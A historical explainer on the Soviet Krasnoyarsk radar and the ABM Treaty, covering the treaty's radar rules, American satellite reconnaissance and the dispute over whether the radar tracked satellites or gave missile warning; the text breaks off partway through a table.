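# The Krasnoyarsk Radar and the Detection of Cheating on the ABM Treaty

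## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and how was compliance to be checked?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a very large Soviet radar in central Siberia. American satellites found it in July 1983, while it was under construction. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, and the 1972 ABM Treaty barred both superpowers from putting a radar in such a place to warn of missile attack or direct a defence against one. The Soviet government said for six years that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed, then admitted a violation in October 1989. The radar never went into operation. American photo analysts called the site Abalakovo, and Russian writers call it Yeniseysk.

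Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It took effect that October and lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002. The treaty limited defences against strategic ballistic missiles, which carry nuclear warheads through space from one continent to another. Article II lists what such a defence consisted of at the time: interceptor missiles, launchers to fire them, and radars to find the incoming warheads and guide the interceptors.

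### Why two rivals agreed to stay exposed

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in a June 1972 briefing that a limit on missile defences removes one reason to keep adding missiles. If one side covers its whole country with interceptors, the other can no longer be sure that its missiles would get through in retaliation. It therefore builds more missiles, or puts several separately aimed warheads on each, a technique that was ready for use by then. The first side then needs more interceptors. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified documents, quotes the briefing.

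The road to that position was less principled than the briefing suggests. In May 1969 Kissinger had told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest". The administration wanted a defence of its own, partly as a bargaining chip, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Neither government had an effective defence to give up. The Soviet Union already had 64 interceptors defending Moscow, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), estimates that they could handle an attack of only six to eight missiles.

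A ban on nationwide defences would have been worth little if either side could build one in a few months. The negotiators therefore also wanted to prevent breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability. According to the Arms Control Association's *How a Limited National Missile Defense Would Impact the ABM Treaty*, the core of the treaty is that neither country has a defence against the other's missile force and neither can build one quickly.

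### Radars as the slow part

That aim led the negotiators to focus on radars. A country can build interceptors in a factory and keep them in storage, and the treaty's numerical limit covers only those "at launch sites". But a radar that can track warheads across a continent is the size of an office block, takes years to build, and is built in the open.

A little over four years after the treaty was signed, the CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* (1976) described a radar that the Soviets were building in the north of their country. While construction was still under way, the paper gave the size of the antenna, about 340 feet wide and 260 feet high, and located a large control building some 2,500 feet away from it.

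If a treaty bans such radars outside a few agreed places, a government that wants a nationwide defence has to begin by building them illegally, which is the slowest and most conspicuous step. This gives the other side lead time, meaning the months or years between the first visible sign of a forbidden capability and the day it can be used. American officials still read the rule this way in 1988, when Colin Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser, asked the president to decide how to treat the Krasnoyarsk radar. The staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* states that the legal and policy experts of all the agencies agreed that the ban on these large radars was essential to the treaty, because they take years to build and so give notice of a move towards a nationwide defence.

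This reasoning has a weakness. Lead time runs from the start of construction, so every large radar already standing shortens it, including legal radars that could help a missile defence. The treaty could not ban them all, since both countries wanted early warning of an attack. Most of its rules on radars are meant to let governments have the ones they need while keeping those radars useless for missile defence.

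### The four rules

Under the general prohibition in Article I, each party undertook not to deploy a missile defence of its national territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The Department of State (1972) explained the vague word "base" in the letter that submitted the treaty to Nixon. The term covered missile-defence radars, and also radars "deployed for other purposes" if they were capable enough to serve as the groundwork for a nationwide system.

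As exceptions, Article III allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos. Each defended area had to fit within a circle of 150 kilometres' radius and could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its area around Moscow, more than 3,000 kilometres from Krasnoyarsk. Its missile-defence radars there had to stand within at most six circles, each three kilometres across. It could put missile-defence radars nowhere else except at test ranges, which Article IV exempts.

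Article VI(a) of the treaty forbids giving other equipment, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to counter strategic missiles. Article VI(b) covers early-warning radars. Under it, each party undertook not to deploy new ones "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The Department of State said this was to make it less likely that the radars could help defend places in the interior. A radar on the coast facing out to sea detects incoming warheads, but they then pass overhead and behind it. The same radar placed far inland and facing across the country can track them for longer over the territory to be defended.

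The fourth rule, Agreed Statement F, is in a companion document, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of the signing. It caps the strength of phased-array radars, whatever their stated purpose, but lists several exceptions. The Krasnoyarsk dispute arose from one of them.

### Phased arrays and the number three million

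An older radar scans the sky by turning its antenna. A phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with many small antennas, all sending the same signal, and it steers the beam by changing when each one transmits. For example, a row of antennas might be spaced one metre apart and use a wavelength of two metres, roughly that of the big Soviet radars. If all of them transmit at the same instant, the waves add up straight ahead and largely cancel elsewhere. To tip the beam 30 degrees to one side, the electronics delay each antenna's signal by 1.7 billionths of a second relative to the one before it, the time a radio wave takes to travel half a metre. Because no part has to move, the beam can jump to another part of the sky almost at once. One radar can therefore track many objects by pointing the beam at each in turn, which a missile defence needs to do when facing hundreds of warheads.

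How far such a radar can search depends mainly on two quantities, and the negotiators multiplied them together. In Agreed Statement F a radar's "potential" is its mean emitted power in watts times its antenna area in square metres; engineers call this the power-aperture product. A short calculation shows why it is a sensible measure. Let a radar with mean power *P* sweep a region of sky of angular size *Ω* in a time *t*. At distance *R*, the energy falling on each square metre is *Pt*/(*ΩR*²). A target with radar cross-section *σ* scatters some of it back, the echo spreads out over an area of 4π*R*², and a receiving antenna of area *A* collects

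*E* = *P t σ A* / (4π *Ω R*⁴).

If the target, the region of sky and the search time are fixed, the strength of the echo depends only on *PA* divided by the fourth power of the distance. Ignoring noise and losses, two radars with equal *PA* search equally well, and doubling the range requires sixteen times the *PA*.

The cap was three million watt-square-metres, a figure taken from the smaller of two missile-defence radars that the United States was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Any radar above the cap was therefore at least as strong as one that a party to the treaty meant to use for shooting down warheads. The Department of State noted that a radar of that strength would have an "inherent capacity" for missile defence even if its owner had built it for air traffic control.

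The Krasnoyarsk radar had separate buildings for transmitting and receiving. The transmitting face measured about 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres. Since the cap on mean power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres was three million, a face of that size allowed 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle draws. The receiving face was larger, about 80 by 80 metres. The definition says only "antenna area", and if the receiving face is the one that counts, the limit drops to under 470 watts. A radar meant to detect objects thousands of kilometres away needs more power than either limit allows. The Soviet government had little prospect of arguing that the radar was under the cap, and relied on an exception instead.

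### A rule that turned on purpose

The cap does not apply to radars that Articles III, IV and VI allow, to radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", or to those used to verify compliance. Whether a large phased-array radar in the middle of Siberia was legal therefore depended on its purpose.

| Purpose of a large phased-array radar | Where the Soviet Union could put it | Allowed near Krasnoyarsk? |
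|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Inside the permitted area around Moscow, or at test ranges | No |
| Early warning of missile attack | On the periphery, facing outward | No |
| Tracking objects in space | Anywhere | Yes |
| Verifying compliance | Anywhere | Yes |
| Anything else, such as air traffic control | Nowhere, if above three million | No |

A satellite photograph shows a radar's location, orientation and size, but not what its owner intends to do with it. The negotiators also wrote down no test for telling a space-tracking radar from an early-warning radar, although warheads spend most of their flight in space, so a radar that can detect them can also detect satellites.

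The American government had wanted something stricter. In July 1971 the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* told the delegation to seek a rule that either side could build new large phased-array radars only if both agreed. A Department of Defense paper for the working group preparing the American position gives the threshold then under discussion as one million watt-square-metres, a third of the final figure. In March 1972 Nixon, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, was still telling his negotiators to press for strict limits and to withhold final acceptance of the early-warning rule until the question of other large radars was settled. If mutual agreement had been required, the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar would hardly have mattered, since the Soviet Union would have needed American consent to build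 it. The two sides instead signed an agreement that set a higher cap, made exceptions for radars built for certain purposes, and did not require consent.

The wording also has a smaller gap. Under Article II, a missile-defence radar counts as a component of a defence once it is under construction. The treaty has no such clause for early-warning radars, only an undertaking not to "deploy" them, and a half-finished building is not obviously deployed. In 1988 the American agencies treated the rule as a ban on construction. This reading fits the rule's purpose, since a ban that applied only once the radar was switched on would give no lead time.

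### Watching from outside

Article XII left checking to "national technical means of verification", and neither side had a right to send inspectors. The treaty does not define the phrase, which refers to a state's own satellites and other sensors that can observe the other country without entering it. In a 1977 report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, RAND took it to mean mainly reconnaissance satellites. In his instructions of March 1972, Nixon also dropped a planned American statement on "selective direct observation", apparently the negotiators' term for looking at sites on the ground.

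The treaty relied on satellites and other "national technical means" of verification instead of inspectors. Article XII forbids each side to interfere with the other's means, so disabling a satellite that was checking compliance would have been a violation. It also forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede such checking, but does not require either country to change its existing construction practices. A country that had always built under a roof could continue to do so. This exception mattered little for a radar, because a roof over an 80-metre antenna face would itself have been conspicuous.

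These arrangements were suited to checking rules about location and size. They were less certain to catch a government trying hard to cheat. The same RAND report examined whether national technical means could give adequate warning of a concealed Soviet effort to gain a major advantage in strategic weapons.

### A private room in Geneva

Because satellite photographs might not settle every question, Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which the two governments could raise doubts about compliance and situations "which may be considered ambiguous". The Department of State expected that one party would bring up something its satellites had seen and the other would supply information to clear it up. Supplying this information was voluntary.

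The two governments settled the details in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (December 1972) and in regulations of May 1973. Each country sent a commissioner and a deputy. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, or sooner if either commissioner asked, and took turns chairing the meetings. The proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them without the other's consent. This secrecy let a government explain a military site, or quietly stop an activity, without publicly backing down.

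The commission had no judge and no vote, so it could act only when both governments agreed. If they agreed that a radar was forbidden, they could also agree on how to dismantle it, and Article VIII required that to happen in the shortest possible agreed time. If one government kept denying a violation, the commission could only meet again. The other government could then withdraw under Article XV, on six months' notice, by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Or it could declare a material breach under general treaty law, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, which would entitle it to suspend or end the treaty. Ending the treaty by either route would also have released the Soviet Union from every limit on where it built its radars.

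## How was the Krasnoyarsk radar found, and why not sooner?

A ban on slow, conspicuous construction gives early warning of cheating only if someone sees the construction. American analysts first saw the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, when one of its two main buildings already had its full framework, and concluded that the Soviets had been building it for at least two years. The fullest public account of the find is the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a then-secret report from the Washington office that studied satellite photographs for the US intelligence agencies. The copy that the government released in 2011 shows the order of the Krasnoyarsk photographs but omits their dates.

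### Six looks at a building site

The site lay about 35 kilometres from Abalakovo, after which the Americans named the radar, and 760 kilometres from the nearest border. Its two antenna buildings stood 840 metres apart. The transmitter was 45 metres long and 37 high. The receiver was 95 metres long and would be 86 high when finished. The analysts recognised the design because the Soviets had built or were building radars of the same type at Pechora, Lyaki, Sary-Shagan and Mishelevka.

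Crews built the transmitter's face by stacking prefabricated blocks of antenna elements from the ground up. On the receiver, they first fixed steel beams to the sloping face to hold the blocks later. Both jobs took place in the open, and the analysts could see how far up each face the work had reached from one picture to the next.

| Picture | Transmitter | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Framework complete, gaps in walls and roof, blocks three-quarters of the way up | Under cloud |
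| 2 | Blocks up to the top, supports going in to hold the stack | Framework about 90 per cent complete, beams going up the face |
| 3 | Supports still going in, more wall and roof panels | Framework within one storey of the top |
| 4 | Supports complete, a horizontal beam locking them across the top | Work on the top floor |
| 5 | No change reported | All beams in place |
| 6 | Weatherproof panels going over the top of the stack | Roof going on, side walls finished, back still open |

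The report mentions no camouflage. In the first picture the weather did the hiding, and the analysts saw only the smaller building.

### Telling the age of a radar

None of these pictures showed the start of work, so the National Photographic Interpretation Center estimated the date by comparing Krasnoyarsk with radars whose construction its analysts had followed earlier. In the latest pictures, the Krasnoyarsk transmitter was at about the same stage as Pechora's in March 1977, some two and a half years after work began there. It also matched the Sary-Shagan transmitter in September 1982, two years after the first ground scars appeared at that site. Sary-Shagan is the better guide because its transmitter was the same height as the one at Krasnoyarsk, while Pechora's was one and a half times as tall. The center estimated that work at Krasnoyarsk had begun two to two and a half years before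 the latest pictures.

Comparing the receivers gave a different estimate. The Krasnoyarsk receiver resembled the one at Pechora at some point between February and August 1976, 15 to 21 months into construction, and the one at Sary-Shagan after only about a year. The Pechora range is wide because that receiver went up fast. The CIA memorandum of September 1976 described it as in the early stages in February and nearly complete by August. The center reasoned that if the crews at Krasnoyarsk began both buildings together, the receiver was 6 to 12 months behind the usual pace. But they may have started the receiver later, in which case this building, the tallest on the site, was only about a year old when the Americans noticed it.

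The report's summary dates the start of work to between January and July 1981 by counting back from July 1983. But the comparison relies on pictures taken after the discovery, and counting back from those would put the start a few months later. Early 1981 is therefore the earliest likely date, and the right one for a cautious estimate of how much time the Americans lost.

### Twenty months without a search satellite

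The radar's two buildings would have fitted inside one square kilometre, and the Soviet Union covered 22 million. The United States searched for sites whose location it didn't know with the KH-9, a satellite that took its pictures on film. Each sweep of its cameras covered a strip of ground about 500 kilometres long. According to The Space Review's *The flight of the Big Bird (part 4)*, one mission could usually photograph the whole Soviet Union, weather permitting. The satellite dropped its film in capsules, aircraft caught them over the Pacific, and Kodak developed the film in Rochester, New York. Interpreters in Washington then compared it with film from the previous mission, starting with the most important targets, such as missile ranges and certain airfields. They would have reached a new clearing in the Siberian forest late if nobody had asked about it, and they might not have noticed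 it at all.

Other satellites took close-ups. The KH-8 photographed small areas in great detail, often ones that a KH-9 mission had flagged. The KH-11, in service from the end of 1976, could deliver a picture in about an hour instead of days or weeks. But it took single frames or strips, and somebody had to decide where to point it, a decision known as tasking. When budgets tightened, some intelligence officials argued that the KH-11 could do the searching too. The Space Review's *Above Top Secret* quotes a former official of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran the satellites, who disagreed and said the KH-11 "couldn't do the HEX mission" (HEX is short for Hexagon, the KH-9's code name).

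By the early 1980s the office was phasing out the KH-9. It had only a few left, had turned down proposals to build more, and spread out the remaining launches. The KH-9 launched in June 1980 lasted 261 days, until February or March 1981. The next flew for 208 days, from May 1982 until about December, and the one after that was launched in June 1983. The United States therefore had no KH-9 in orbit for roughly twenty of the twenty-eight months between March 1981 and July 1983. The longer of the two gaps, about fourteen months, began around the time the Soviets broke ground.

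In January 1982, in the middle of that gap, the office launched an old KH-8 that engineers had modified a decade earlier to cover wider areas. The film may never have come back. According to The Space Review, this probably made no difference because the KH-9 was returning so much film, but by the magazine's own dates, no KH-9 was returning film that winter.

### The mission that should have seen it

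The gaps do not fully explain the delay, because the KH-9 of 1982 flew for almost seven months while work was under way. Interpreters may have overlooked the site in its photographs, but most likely no clear picture of the place existed. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's report describes the radar as already half built when "first imaged", and it dates the start of work by comparison with other radars. Analysts who had just found an illegal radar would surely have gone back through the old film. If they had found a usable picture of the clearing from 1982, they could have used it to date the work, as they did with the scarred ground at Sary-Shagan.

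Cloud is the most obvious explanation for the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, published in March 1985, blamed cloudy weather and also the "long Arctic night over Siberia", but the radar was too far south for an Arctic night. It stood just south of 58 degrees north, about the latitude of Gothenburg in Sweden, where the sun is up for six hours even in late December. Pechora is some 800 kilometres farther north, and even there the CIA could describe the state of the building site in February.

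Even a clear picture might not have been enough to identify the radar sooner. The Soviets were also building a large missile-defence radar near Pushkino, just outside Moscow, where the treaty allowed one. The CIA's 1983 survey *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities* records that crews were clearing the ground by May 1978 but that analysts could not tell what the site was for until July 1980. That took 26 months, even though American interpreters watched the district closely because the Soviet Union's only missile defence was there. The Krasnoyarsk radar was identified 24 to 30 months after work began, which was hardly late compared with Pushkino.

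This also helps explain how such a large radar went unnoticed. The 25-storey building, which would have been easy to see in open forest, did not exist for much of the period in question. In 1982 the site may have consisted of cleared ground, foundations, a construction camp and part of the smaller transmitter, and many new industrial sites in Siberia looked like that from above.

### What the Americans expected

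Satellite tasking depends partly on what analysts expect to find. Nine months before the discovery, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982) gave the US intelligence agencies' joint view and recorded their disagreements, including one about radars. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that a defence reaching beyond the western Soviet Union would need four or five new radars in the interior, where they would be harder to attack. They assumed that each would cover all directions and work at a higher frequency than the early-warning radars on the periphery. The Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence thought the peripheral radars would be enough, and saw "no basis in evidence" for expecting others.

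According to the estimate, interior radars of the kind the treaty prohibited had "not yet been observed to be under construction". The center's later dating implies that crews near Abalakovo had already been at work for 15 to 21 months by then.

The estimate also got the order of events wrong. It predicted that the network of interior radars would come only after an open Soviet break with the treaty, which it gave about a 10 to 30 per cent chance of happening in the 1980s. It did not predict that the Soviet Union would build a single radar in the interior, facing one direction and of the same type as the new early-warning radars on the periphery, while still claiming to comply with the treaty.

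Three of the other new radars, at Sary-Shagan, Mishelevka and Olenegorsk, stood beside older early-warning radars that the Americans already had reason to photograph. Abalakovo had no older radar. *Soviet ABM Breakout*, a Wall Street Journal editorial from August 1983, placed the Abalakovo radar near fields of intercontinental missiles. American satellites must have photographed those fields often, but a close-up of a missile silo does not show a forest a hundred kilometres away.

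### Which satellite made the find?

The news leaked within weeks. The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak reported it in the *New York Post* on 27 July 1983. *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), a short paper published on 5 August by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, added that a satellite had photographed the site "on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union".

Which satellite found the radar is not public. A routine sweep suggests a KH-9, and a new one had been launched in June, but it returned its film in four main capsules over a 275-day mission. If its controllers had spaced the capsules evenly, the first would have come down in August at the earliest, after the story was in print. Either they released one early, or the pictures came from another satellite, perhaps a KH-11.

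### How much lead time was left

The radar was only half built when it was found, and was still years from being usable. The center expected the buildings to be complete on the outside by 1986. Fitting out and testing the electronics would take longer, and little of that work would be visible from above. In March 1985 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the radar would enter service in 1987. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, cited a secret 1984 government report predicting that it would be operational by 1988.

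In talks in October 1988, about a year after American forecasters had expected the radar to be running, the Soviets said the remaining work would take three or four years. That would have meant completion in late 1991 or 1992. The table uses early 1981 as the start of work, and it uses the middle of the year where a source gives only the year.

| Expected in service | Total lead time | Used up by July 1983 | Left after the find |
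|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (American forecast) | 6½ years | 2½ years | 4 years |
| 1988 (American forecast) | 7½ years | 2½ years | 5 years |
| Late 1991 to late 1992 (Soviet estimate) | 10½ to 11½ years | 2½ years | 8 to 9 years |

The Soviet estimate is somewhat suspect, since a radar that was years from working looked less like a threat. The dispute may also have slowed construction. But the American dates were certainly too early. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described the station as unfinished in 1987, when three members of Congress toured it. A Russian military spokesman told The Moscow Times (2013) that older generations of radar had taken five to nine years to deploy. Starting from early 1981, that would put deployment between 1986 and 1990, and the Soviet estimate was later still.

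Whichever of these dates is used, the Americans lost between a fifth and two-fifths of the lead time before they knew about the radar. They still had time to react because it was so slow to build. The same spokesman said that Russia's newer early-warning radars, which crews assemble on site from factory-made containers, take 12 to 18 months. If the Soviets had been able to build that fast in 1981, the radar would have been working before it was first photographed.

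### A picture from outside the government

For almost four years, people outside the two governments argued about the radar without seeing it. The American photographs were secret, so the public relied on official statements and leaks. In April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite photograph of the site issued by the Space Media Network, a commercial company in Sweden. The best pictures on open sale at the time came from the French SPOT satellite, launched the year before, and showed details down to about ten metres. At that resolution the receiver building is nine or ten pixels long, enough to locate it on a map but far too few to show the blocks on an antenna face.

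The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), a column of short news items, reported that the photograph "appeared to confirm" the American charge of a treaty violation. The photograph could confirm only part of the charge, that a very large installation stood deep inside Siberia. Anyone could now check this, but the Soviet government had never denied it. The government said the radar was there to track satellites.

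## How did analysts test the claim that it tracked satellites?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was legal if the Soviet Union was building it to track satellites. Reagan (1987) accepted this in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, telling Congress that the treaty allows space-tracking radars "without regard to location or orientation". Analysts therefore had to show that the radar's design, position and direction made little sense for tracking satellites.

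### The Soviet case

The claim was plausible because Soviet early-warning radars did track satellites. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the first two generations to radars that Soviet engineers had developed for space surveillance and anti-satellite weapons. A 1972 Soviet plan gave the early-warning radars a second role, tracking objects in orbit.

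In the United States too, early-warning and missile-defence radars did most satellite tracking part-time, according to *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a scientists' group that supported arms control. But the United States had also built at least one large phased-array radar mainly for satellite tracking. The area around the Soviet radar had a history of space tracking as well. RussianSpaceWeb's *Russian ground control and tracking network* lists a station at Yeniseisk, the town just north of the radar site, in the network the Soviets had set up by October 1957.

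Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet commissioner in the Standing Consultative Commission, gave the official explanation in 1983. The exchange was officially secret, and as late as December 1986 a British minister told Parliament only that the Americans had received no satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986). But Gertz had published much of the exchange in August 1985, from a leaked American report.

The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told Starodubov that the radar broke the treaty and asked him to halt construction until the two governments had resolved the matter. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar's specific mission was to track objects in space. It would, he said, follow the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk, and help check that both countries kept their obligations in outer space. His answer drew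 on two exemptions in Agreed Statement F, one for space tracking and one for verification. The Soviets also reportedly told the Americans that the radar's function would become clear once it was finished, an assurance nobody could test without letting them finish it.

### Could it see the spacecraft?

The Americans could check Starodubov's claim about manned flights because the paths of those flights were well known. Ellis replied that the radar could not observe the launch, entry into orbit or landing of any manned Soviet spacecraft then in use. He also saw no practical use for it in future manned programmes.

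Simple geometry supports him. The inclination of an orbit, its angle to the equator, is also the highest latitude that a spacecraft on it passes over. Soviet crews of the period flew at an inclination of about 51.6 degrees, and the radar stood at 58.1 degrees north, so they always passed at least 720 kilometres south of it. The radar faced north-east. Podvig gives the sector that radars of this type cover as about 110 degrees, which puts the right-hand edge of the coverage just south of due east. A line along that edge reaches latitude 51.6 only after about 2,200 kilometres. At a distance *d*, the curve of the Earth, whose radius is *R*, hides anything lower than

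*h* = *R* (1/cos(*d*/*R*) − 1),

which for 2,200 kilometres comes to about 400 kilometres. Soviet space stations usually flew lower than that, and newly launched capsules much lower. If the sector was 120 degrees wide, as the Federation of American Scientists assumed, the limit drops to about 300 kilometres, and a station might just have skimmed the edge of the beam at the horizon.

Launches and landings were even further out of the radar's view. The launch site at Tyuratam, some 2,400 kilometres to the west-south-west, and the capsules' landing area in Kazakhstan were both behind the antenna. The American analysts also considered flights at inclinations of up to 70 degrees and concluded that the radar would not improve existing coverage of those either.

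Both launch sites are west of Krasnoyarsk, but Gertz's article and Robert Jastrow, a space scientist it quotes, place them to the east. The mistake weakens the American argument, because a radar facing north-east would have been better placed to follow launches from sites to its east.

Ellis had equally good grounds for telling Starodubov that the radar could make no meaningful contribution to checking American compliance with the ABM Treaty or any other agreement. But these arguments did not rule out satellite tracking in general, because many unmanned satellites flew on steeper orbits that crossed the beam. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the radar could track less than 10 per cent of the satellites then in orbit, and that the large radars at Moscow already covered those. The 10 per cent figure, which was based on comparable American radars, may be too low, because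 the Earth turns beneath every orbit and a satellite that misses the beam on one pass can cross it on another.

### The lean of the antennas

Both antenna faces leaned back 20 degrees from the vertical, so each pointed 20 degrees above the horizon. A phased-array radar can steer its beam away from that direction, but it then loses strength because the face presents a smaller area to the target. The lean therefore shows which part of the sky the designers cared about most. The National Photographic Interpretation Center compared the angle with those of other Soviet radars.

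| Radar | Purpose, in the center's judgment | Lean of the faces |
|---|---|---|
| Hen House, warning version | Early warning | 20° |
| Hen House, satellite version | Satellite tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | Battle management | 25° |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30°, on four sides |
| Pechora, Lyaki and Sary-Shagan | Early warning | 20° |
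| Krasnoyarsk | Early warning | 20° |

Hen House was the Western name for an older family of radars. Its warning version could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees up, which suits objects arriving from far away. The Soviets had watched satellites across the whole sky by combining radar faces at four different angles, some pointing almost straight up, an arrangement that Krasnoyarsk lacked.

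This comparison is weaker than it looks. Podvig's technical data show that the Hen House radars could steer their beams only from side to side. Each face covered a fixed band of the sky, so tracking satellites required several faces. He lists no such limit for the newer type at Krasnoyarsk, and one of its faces could do work that had once required several.

The radar's single antenna face left much of the sky uncovered. If it scanned 110 of the 360 degrees around it, from the horizon up to 65 degrees, it covered (110/360) × sin 65°, or about 28 per cent, of the visible sky. That would be a strange choice for a costly radar built mainly to track satellites, though adequate for one that tracked them as a secondary task.

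### The direction of the beam

The beam pointed 40 degrees east of north, across eastern Siberia towards Alaska and the northern Pacific. Other Soviet radars covered or would soon cover every other approach, so this was the only gap in the country's radar warning of missile attack. Ellis called the gap obvious and significant when he spoke to Starodubov. The full title of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) describes the radar as closing it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (April 1985), the physicist Michael Lewis called the orientation ideal for plugging the gap and "not very useful for tracking satellites".

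Filling the gap in radar coverage was worth much more for early warning than for space tracking. A defender of the Soviet claim could answer that the gap affected space tracking too, since the same radars did both jobs, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Krasnoyarsk would complete the coverage of space above the Soviet Union. But a satellite returns about every hour and a half, on a track that the Earth's rotation has shifted westward, so another radar can catch it later if it slips through the gap on one pass, while a warhead crosses the gap only once. This difference makes the direction of the beam better evidence than the lean of the antennas.

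The direction the antenna faced also explains why published distances for the radar differ widely. The National Photographic Interpretation Center put it 760 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia. The Federation of American Scientists put it 750 kilometres from that border, 1,400 from the Arctic Ocean and over 5,000 from the Bering Sea. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives a figure of about 4,000 kilometres for the Soviet territory in front of the antenna.

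These figures are compatible. The 760 kilometres is only the site's distance from the periphery at the Mongolian border, which lay to the south, behind the radar. A line drawn north-east along the middle of the beam runs over or close to Soviet land for roughly 4,500 kilometres, as far as the peninsula opposite Alaska. Even if the radar had stood on the Mongolian border, facing the same way, its beam would have crossed all of eastern Siberia.

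### A copy of radars with a known purpose

Ellis's first objection was that the radar resembled others that the Soviets themselves had identified as early-warning radars. This comparison did not depend on American guesses about Soviet intentions.

The Krasnoyarsk receiver was as long as those at Pechora, Lyaki and Sary-Shagan and was on course to reach the same height. The transmitter matched the one at Sary-Shagan, including a 12-metre extension at the back between two lift shafts. The transmitter and receiver were 840 metres apart, within the range set by Pechora (800 metres) and Sary-Shagan (2,700). The National Photographic Interpretation Center did find one unusual feature, a pair of extensions on the sides of the receiver building, each 30 by 24 metres. The equivalent parts at Pechora were only six metres wide. The center did not say what the extra space was for or treat it as a sign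 that the radar had a different purpose.

In *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985), a high-ranking State Department official said the Krasnoyarsk radar was not the kind the Soviets used for space tracking and was in the wrong place for it. Several outside specialists agreed.

The lean of the antennas added no independent evidence to the match in design, since analysts should have expected a 20-degree lean in any radar of the Pechora type, whatever the Soviets meant to use it for. A government can also use a standard type of building for a new purpose, much as the Soviets had adapted their early space-surveillance radars for warning. Two of Ellis's other points, that the radar would be able to track ballistic missiles and perform missile-defence functions, did even less to distinguish between the explanations, because any large phased-array radar can do the first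 and has some capacity for the second.

### How outside experts reached the wrong answer

The Federation of American Scientists had most of the government's facts about the radar's location and direction, but not the photographs. Its analysts, John Pike and Jonathan Rich, agreed that the radar was unlikely to be for routine satellite tracking. They also ruled out early warning, because the radar was so badly placed for it that they thought "late warning radar" would be a better name. By the formula above, the Earth hides anything lower than about 2,600 kilometres at a distance of 5,000 kilometres. The radar could not detect a missile as it left a submarine in the Bering Sea, and would never detect one that flew a low path to a target in eastern Siberia.

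Pike and Rich concluded that the radar was most likely for guiding anti-satellite weapons. Soviet interceptors of the time went into orbit and could take up to three hours to reach a target. Pike and Rich thought the Soviets were working on a quicker interceptor that would climb directly to its target over Soviet territory, perhaps within 30 minutes. A radar at Krasnoyarsk could track the target and guide the interceptor with little warning of the attack.

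This argument defended the Soviet position better than anything Starodubov had offered. Agreed Statement F does not limit the reasons for tracking an object in space, and until 1975 the United States had used its own phased-array radars in an anti-satellite system. If Pike and Rich were right, the radar could be both a serious military threat and legal.

The error was to assume that the Soviets would have chosen a good site. A badly placed early-warning radar still gives some warning, and a government may accept less warning for other reasons. The American government also struggled with this point. The secret report that Gertz obtained found that a radar on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes of missile warning, and by his account it ruled out early warning as the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose. But the National Photographic Interpretation Center had judged that the radar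 was for early warning, and intelligence officials told Kaplan in 1985 that this was the most likely explanation.

Pike and Rich also misidentified the design. They thought Krasnoyarsk, Pechora and Lyaki were smaller versions of the four-sided missile-defence radar at Pushkino, but the photographs showed two quite different types. Those pictures would have given them a strong reason to reconsider early warning, since Krasnoyarsk looked like a radar the Soviets were already building for that purpose. Soviet records, including an internal note of December 1986 published by George Washington University, later confirmed that Krasnoyarsk was meant for early warning.

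### Six features inside the building

By 1988 the Soviets had changed their argument and were offering to show that the radar lacked the equipment for early warning. On 27 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, the Soviet government announced that it was giving the radar to the Academy of Sciences for an international space research centre. Four days later, Soviet and American experts met at the Soviet mission in Geneva. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988) records that a Soviet expert named Sidorov listed six features that he said prevented the radar from giving early warning.

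The table gives his list of features and the time he said it would take to change each one. The last column covers what a satellite could have established.

| Feature, according to Sidorov | Time to change it | Could a satellite check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No computers or programs for handling large amounts of data in real time | 2 to 3 years | No |
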